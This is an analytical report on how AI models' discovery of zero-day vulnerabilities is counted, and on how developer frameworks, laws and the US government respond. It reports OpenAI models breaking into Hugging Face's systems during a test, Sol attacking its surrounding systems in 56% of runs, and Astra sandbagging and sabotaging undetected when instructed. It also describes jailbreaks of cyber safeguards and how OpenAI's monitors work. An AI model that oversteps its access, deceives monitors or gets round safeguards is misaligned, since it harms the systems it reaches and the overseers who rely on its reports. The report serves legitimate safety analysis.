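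The US may have set a threshold without publishing it. On 3 August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as covering their hacking abilities. The White House did not disclose the document or what the tests measure, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, as CBS News (2026) reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Outsiders therefore cannot check a model against any threshold it contains. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal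 government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

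## What does a count of zero-days show?

A count of zero-days shows that a model, with some budget and some human help, led people to real flaws. The count is a poor measure of the model's capability unless readers also know the number of attempts, the amount of help, and how other tools perform on the same software. Published counts usually omit this information, and some mix confirmed vulnerabilities with unchecked guesses.

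The largest public count is on a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, it showed these totals:

| What the number counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
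| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. The dashboard's rows are not successive stages of one process. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. The totals also combine several Claude models, so they can't be used to tell whether any one model has reached a capability threshold.

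### The dispute over "thousands"

In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells vulnerability data, objected that the announcement named only one CVE (a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known flaws). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity has been comparing Anthropic's claims with public records since then.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixed flaws, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 37,966 findings. Garrity wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure". Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

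The counts are accurate, but some of the conclusions are too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site that runs its own small AI search for vulnerabilities, points out that maintainers had patched 629 flaws. The figure of 217 covers only those marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The 629 patches are about 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers but less than 2% of all candidates. The second percentage is a poor measure of the maintainers' work because it includes candidates that had not been reported to them.

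Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own entries. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic had counted many bugs more than once, and it lowered three of its totals in November for this reason. VulnCheck also took the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic counts an entry as withdrawn if the flaw was already known.

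Many of the reports were also recent, so the low fix rate partly reflects how little time volunteers have had. The ledger listed 2,096 reported but unfixed flaws in September, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 4,866 for November.

By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings. This settled part of the dispute, because Claude models had clearly found thousands of real bugs. Whether thousands of those bugs are serious vulnerabilities depends on who rates them.

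### One batch of reports, two success rates

The best public check on a batch of AI findings comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In November, its maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects on request. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, published the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

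| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly reported that something needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but the problem was a vulnerability in only 5 of the 45 (11%). A developer's "accuracy rate" therefore means little unless readers know whether it counts every problem that needed fixing or only vulnerabilities. In the completely wrong report, the scanner's suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

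Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. Some of the difference is because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

The scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so the batch can't show how reliable the scanner's more serious findings are. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a separate check, in which professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 fit to report under Anthropic's disclosure rules. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

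The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% measures only whether bugs are real. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker normally can't reach the affected code. The rate also covers only about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

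### How serious are the flaws?

Models tend to overrate the severity of their own findings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Even 51.3% may be too high for the whole collection, because maintainers usually rate a flaw when they publish a security advisory, and they are less likely to publish one for a trivial flaw. However, they may also play down problems in their own software, which would lower the figure. In May, the outside firms had confirmed 62.4% of a different sample as high or critical, so more than one group of reviewers has found the model's ratings inflated.

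Some of the findings are very serious. One of the published flaws let anyone bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator rights. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, allowed forged security certificates.

VulnCheck uses attacks as another measure of a flaw's importance. By November, it had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. This is weak evidence that the other 440 are harmless, because attacks would also be rare if coordinated disclosure worked. Attackers may also ignore a serious flaw if stolen passwords are easier to use.

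### Is the flaw new?

A model can appear to discover a flaw that it already knew. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a model that passed an ExploitBench task by recalling a known flaw other than the one in the task. The exploit worked, so the model was scored as having exploited the task's flaw, which it had not used.

CyberGym tests models on known vulnerabilities, and the results depend on whether any crash counts or only one caused by the target flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that leading models succeed more than 95% of the time when any crash counts. Mythos Preview scored 83% when the crash had to come from the target flaw. Some of the other crashes may come from real flaws, even unknown ones, but the score doesn't identify which ones.

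A flaw in real software can also become known before its finder reports it. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic contacted them. The model may have found these flaws independently, so they are still evidence of its skill. But they should count as zero-days only if the maintainers didn't know about them when the model found them.

The number of public identifiers (CVEs) doesn't reliably match the number of flaws. At least four findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVEs each, and some flaws are fixed without getting one. Of the roughly 95 CVEs listed on the dashboard, 37 are for three programs: wolfSSL, LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. Applying a framework that refers to "many" systems, as OpenAI's does, would require counting programs as well as flaws.

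### How the number of runs changes the result

A model that rarely finds a flaw can still find one if it gets enough attempts. Suppose each run has a probability *q* of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent. The probability that one run misses it is 1 − *q*, and the probability that all *n* runs miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one run finds it is therefore:

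*p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

For example, if a run succeeds one time in a thousand (*q* = 0.001), the probability of at least one find in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Success rate per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

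A model that finds a particular flaw in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average has a 95% chance of finding it within 3,000 runs. A model with ten times that success rate needs only 300 runs for the same chance. If both find the flaw, they will look equal in a list of discoveries, even though the first model's developer paid for ten times as many runs.

Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs. If only one of those runs found the 27-year-old flaw, the best estimate of the success rate is 1 in 1,000 per run. A second tester who repeated the entire search with the same model and budget would then have a 37% chance of missing the flaw, even though it exists.

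Real runs are not fully independent, because copies of one model share blind spots. If the model cannot understand a certain kind of flaw, *q* is zero and more runs won't help. Anthropic also starts its runs from different files, so some are much more likely to succeed than others. More runs also produce more false reports. If one run in twenty produces a false report, a thousand runs leave people with about 50 to reject.

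### How much of the work did the model do?

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that it was unclear under what conditions the discoveries were made and what part people played in them. Anthropic had answered this for some cases, such as the FreeBSD exploit and the browser attacks. But the dashboard totals omit these details, so readers can't tell how many findings needed a person's help.

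People also influence a count before the model starts work, by supplying the source code, building the harness and choosing which software to search. A neglected program is likely to contain more easy-to-find flaws than a heavily tested one.

A company that wants its software fixed has little reason to care whether an engineer helped find a vulnerability, but this matters to someone applying a safety framework. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires work "without human intervention", so a discovery that relied on an expert's hint about where to look should count for less toward that threshold.

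### What would other tools have found?

To learn what a new model adds, testers need to know what conventional tools and older models would find in the same software with a similar budget. In June, the research group Epoch AI tried to work this out for Mythos Preview from the public evidence.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend since early 2025 in building exploits. It estimated the lead at about seven months, with a wide margin of error, from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

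Epoch AI could not say the same about finding flaws, because every suitable benchmark was saturated. Instead, it counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may be partly due to spending rather than a better model. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

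There is evidence that weaker systems were already good at finding zero-days. Before Mythos Preview's launch, AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability searches, reported that its system had found all 12 zero-days in one announcement by OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts have examined for years. AISLE also says that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. However, recognising a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program. A fair comparison would give the small models the whole program and count their false alarms.

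curl provides a more detailed baseline. Its developers had run conventional code analysers and fuzzers on it for years. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, adds that other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos Preview then reported five vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed one, with low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than the earlier tools had.

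Epoch AI inferred that the older tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl. Later results make it more likely that the scan missed flaws. According to AISLE (2026), Stenberg's post prompted a surge of research that led to a record 18 CVEs in one curl release. AISLE found six of them, the AI-powered organisation with the next-highest count found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. AISLE is advertising its own product, but curl's maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability, so the total does not depend on AISLE's judgement.

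Controlled comparisons between models are more informative than these counts. In Anthropic's regular test on open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. That suggests a real improvement in discovery, though not every crash is a vulnerability. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main practical advantage was that it reported fewer false positives and judged severity better than older models. This is consistent with Garrity's finding that Claude still overrates severity, since a model can be better than its predecessors and still often be wrong.

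### What can outsiders check?

Coordinated disclosure keeps the details of most findings from outsiders. The word "disclosed" can also mislead, because on Anthropic's dashboard it means "reported to maintainers", as a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) pointed out. VulnCheck describes 7,349 findings as "made public", but for most of them the ledger shows only a cryptographic hash, a status and perhaps a severity rating.

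The hashes will let anyone check later whether Anthropic has changed a claim or its original severity rating, but a maintainer's fix is better evidence that the claim was correct. Anthropic says the number of patches is a slower but more reliable guide to impact than its true positive rate.

Outsiders may wait indefinitely for details of some findings. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing details of a flaw, but OSS Scanner's unvalidated reports have no such deadline. Flaws that companies find and fix in their own products may never appear in the ledger.

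The public figures have also been inconsistent. In September, Garrity found 82 CVEs in Anthropic's main ledger but 70 in its separate CVE list. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat small changes in the totals as meaningful, though it doesn't cast doubt on the individual flaws.

curl has gone furthest towards openness, mostly to cope with its workload. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October, people must report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been less than high severity. Anyone can therefore read the reports in the November batch and challenge the maintainers' verdicts, which is impossible for most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates.

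### When a search finds nothing

A confirmed zero-day proves that the model could find such a flaw with the harness, budget and human help it had, even if later searches fail. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because the software may have no flaws left, the model may lack the skill, or the search may have been too short.

In August, two of the best-known AI systems found no more flaws in curl, although it still contained many. Stenberg reported on 24 August that Mythos "can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security tool showed an empty list. Within days, AISLE had found six vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Anthropic later found a high-severity one too, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November (Stenberg, 2026). By then, 18 CVEs were waiting for curl's next release.

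Testers can calculate how much a failed search rules out. If 1,000 independent runs all miss a flaw that is known to exist, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate per run is below about 0.3%. But an attacker who makes more runs could still succeed at a much lower rate. At 0.03%, a tester with 1,000 runs would have a 74% chance of missing the flaw, while an attacker with 10,000 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it.

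This calculation requires the number of runs, which OpenAI did not publish for VulnLMP. It also requires a flaw that the testers already know about, and a search for zero-days usually doesn't have one.

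## What does crossing a threshold oblige a developer to do?

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, most of its obligations come from commitments it set for itself. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. The main AI safety laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them choose their own thresholds. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company's framework called for those restrictions.

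### OpenAI's promises at High and Critical

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must protect the model's weights from theft and have defences against misuse ready before release. If it uses the model widely inside the company, it must also guard against the model causing harm on its own. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A model that can break into hardened systems could attack OpenAI's own network before release.

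A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads a report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework sets no numerical test for whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

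The rating affects which safeguards a model gets. In September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the family that began with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company treated both as High and gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. Astra, which was rated Critical, got stronger safeguards.

The framework's strictest clause applies only at the Critical threshold. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 did not specify them.

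### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI's longest general pause in training followed the July incident in which two of its models, during an internal test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The pause was not a response to the threshold. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although OpenAI says Astra took no part in the break-in. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

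On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which led to further restrictions. Until then, OpenAI had required its new monitoring system only for training and tests in which strong models used tools. It then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra. Eleven days later, many training and testing jobs were still on hold because staff had not moved them to environments that met the rules.

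In those environments, code that the model writes runs in a stronger sandbox, and network controls are meant to ensure that one break-in isn't enough to reach the internet or OpenAI's other networks. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and tightened the rules on who could open them. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a programming agent.

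The monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A fast model could do a lot of damage in that hour, so alerting staff does more to limit an attack than to prevent one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

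It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed the "halt" clause. It stopped the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest, which would comply if those requirements were the Critical standard. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it finished writing the standard, and its posts give no date for when it did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite of the framework was under way, but OpenAI released Astra two weeks later under the existing one. OpenAI has kept the full report on Astra's safeguards internal, partly because it could help attackers, so outsiders have a list of measures but no published Critical standard to compare it with.

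### Who can use Astra for what

OpenAI's safeguards vary by customer. Ordinary users get Astra with its full cyber restrictions. Security workers can apply for Daybreak Blue, a level of OpenAI's trusted access programme with fewer restrictions. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, while individuals verify their identity and must also switch on extra account security.

The system card gives the share of test requests that each version completed.

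| Type of request | Sol (GPT-5.6), ordinary | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% | 100% |
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that an attacker could use a vulnerability. Defenders need such exploits to decide what to fix first, but an attacker could adapt one for a real attack. For ordinary users, Astra almost never writes them, and it completes fewer of these requests than the weaker Sol did. Astra can write them, since it completes 92% of the same requests for Daybreak Blue users.

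Daybreak Blue keeps some limits. On a separate test of a broader range of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% at this level. But someone who stole a vetted user's account would get the model that writes exploits 92% of the time. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat, and much of the protection now depends on its vetting and account security.

OpenAI also restricts some searching for vulnerabilities. Its monitors are meant to block "chained exploit development" and large-scale vulnerability research by agents for users outside the programme. An ordinary customer should therefore be unable to run a search like Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, even if they don't ask for an exploit.

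### How Anthropic divides Fable from Mythos

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its safeguards follow from a decision about each release. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers, as among the most important. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building an exploit chain, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic deliberately makes them also block many harmless requests that resemble the ambiguous ones, so a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers usually yields something harmless. Anthropic made this margin of blocked harmless requests wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which meant more unjustified refusals for programmers.

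OpenAI's arrangement is more gradual than Anthropic's. A Daybreak Blue user stays on the same product with looser limits, whereas a security team that found Fable too restrictive in June needed access to Mythos. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it introduced three tiers of trusted access.

### Do the safeguards hold?

The UK AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. That is a short time for a group of attackers with similar skills, though few attackers have those skills. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a High model only if its safeguards work, so the lack of verification was a serious gap in the evidence.

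In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The technique therefore had not given access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more refusals during routine programming. It reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

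The two results are hard to compare because the industry has no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily someone could find out about them.

OpenAI tested how often Astra itself refuses, without the additional classifiers and monitors that protect the released product. Other AI systems had written the prompts to get past earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time.

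With those included, OpenAI's automated searches still found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private testing firms found none that met the criteria OpenAI had written for a serious jailbreak, even though they had more information than an ordinary attacker, such as which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI still considers it likely that some broadly effective jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind.

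Safeguards against the model's own misbehavior need different tests. OpenAI built one such test from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning that having no failures in such tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

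Astra's rating led OpenAI to rely more on monitoring, but Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI has seen this mostly when the model was told to do it, and finds Astra better behaved than Sol overall.

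### Cyber attacks in EU, Californian and New York law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess. The definition covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks and gives automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as examples of what could make them worse.

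Of the three sets of rules, the Code is the closest in subject to the developers' thresholds, but it does not distinguish unknown vulnerabilities from known ones or say when a model's ability to find them becomes unacceptable. Signatories must define their own risk tiers, put their frameworks into practice, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

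California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, holds large developers more directly to their own frameworks. They must publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to recognise catastrophic risk, and follow it. They may change it, but must publish the change and their reasons. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not mention unknown vulnerabilities. It defines catastrophic risk by a short list of causes and by the harm from a single incident, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The cyber cause on that list is an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, this covers an AI agent that breaks into a power company by itself. Whether it covers a criminal who asks a model for a zero-day exploit and then carries out the attack personally is much less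 clear, and many developers' thresholds describe that kind of misuse.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its duties depend on the developer's framework and on the harm, and it sets no threshold for finding zero-days.

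Because these laws enforce what a company publishes, it matters which document the company presents as its legal framework. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published this in May, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic similarly separates its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from its compliance document. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* or the *Responsible Scaling Policy* may be harder for a state to enforce, though California's ban on misleading statements might still apply if a company broke such a promise while claiming to keep it.

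### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model. The complaint was about the safeguards that the High rating should have triggered, not about whether the model could find zero-days.

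*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over which safeguards a High cyber rating required. The Midas Project argued that it required safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a High model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it acknowledged having no definitive test for this. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

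The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. In its table, the column of safeguards required for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk beside it. The framework also accepts a model's lack of autonomy as one possible argument that it is safe. But that argument belongs in a safeguards report, and another part of the framework requires a misalignment report for any High model.

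OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint shows that a law like this can turn a loosely written sentence into a legal risk, which gives companies a reason to write more precisely or promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company chooses its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

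Older laws may be more demanding. On 4 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Those laws protect people from the consequences of a break-in, regardless of the model's rating.

### The US government and the June releases

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they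 would choose together with the government. The order states that this part creates no mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the government used a different set of laws, export controls, to impose something close to a licence. After learning of the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether they let the government decide who may merely use a model.

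The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls four days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The report that prompted the order was mainly about finding vulnerabilities and included one demonstration of exploitation. The government therefore acted on weaker evidence of exploitation than any of the developers' zero-day thresholds would require.

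OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were subject to a milder control. On 26 June, the company released them only to a small group of partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government had requested this limit and that OpenAI had shared the partners' names with officials. Fortune (2026) described the first users as customers the government had approved. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one by one, and called the release the first American frontier release under a government-managed access list.

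OpenAI had placed Sol below Critical, so its framework did not require this step. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. It agreed to the step as the quickest way to a broad release while the executive order's framework did not yet exist. The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

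Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the executive order's benchmark and threshold are classified, and that officials share them with developers only "as appropriate". The White House finalised the framework itself in August. The order did not classify it, but CBS News found it still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether finding zero-days counts towards the government's threshold, or whether a model must also exploit them.

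Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, a term the framework does not clearly define. It therefore leaves out open models, for which a check before release matters most because developers cannot recall them.

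## Should a real zero-day finding by itself trigger required safeguards?

Neither the main developers' frameworks nor the AI laws of the EU, California and New York require safeguards merely because a model has found a zero-day. A rule that did would be too blunt, because AI systems have found zero-days since 2024 and it would treat a model that finds a minor bug the same as one that can take over a phone. There is a much better case for setting the trigger at working exploits or exploit chains, with earlier findings prompting an outside review.

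### Arguments for an automatic trigger

A zero-day finding demonstrates part of the ability to break into real software, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for that ability. It is also hard to dismiss as memorisation, which is why Carlini and colleagues chose zero-days for their tests. They did not propose using such findings to trigger safeguards, and a finding shows that a model has some ability but not how much. One success may follow thousands of failed runs or an expert's hint, so a rule about safeguards has to distinguish a lucky find from a dependable skill.

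A zero-day can also be the most expensive part of a serious attack. According to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), exploits for browser zero-days cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. The article cites research by the US policy institute RAND, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after private discovery. A model that produced such exploits cheaply would give small groups something only rich buyers can afford today.

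Those prices are for exploits, though, and a flaw alone is worth much less. Attackers can also do a lot of damage without zero-days. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords, stole data and wrote the ransom notes. The account mentions no unknown vulnerability. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes N-days as more dangerous than zero-days in some ways. A trigger that covered only zero-days would miss these attacks, so a framework would need a second trigger for them.

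A fixed trigger would also make it harder for a company to explain away a result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's wording for its Critical threshold falls well short of this standard. In June, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's Mythos would count as Critical, while two AI models he consulted put the chance at only 20% to 22%. He wrote that if they were right about how OpenAI classifies models, the company was "trying rather hard to avoid Critical classifications".

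A clearer example is Anthropic's threshold for models that "significantly help" certain groups create new biological or chemical weapons. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already gave such help. It rejected that reading because the reading did not match the risks Anthropic had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it can reinterpret after seeing the results. Anthropic also admits in the card that its conclusions about capabilities increasingly rely on subjective judgement.

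A trigger based on a confirmed zero-day would leave less to interpret, but people would still argue about what counts as "confirmed" and "severe". When curl's maintainers reviewed 45 AI-written reports, they found something to fix in 41 and a vulnerability in only 5. A developer facing expensive safeguards would have a strong interest in which number counted, so a workable trigger has to name who confirms a finding and who rates its severity, and neither should be the developer.

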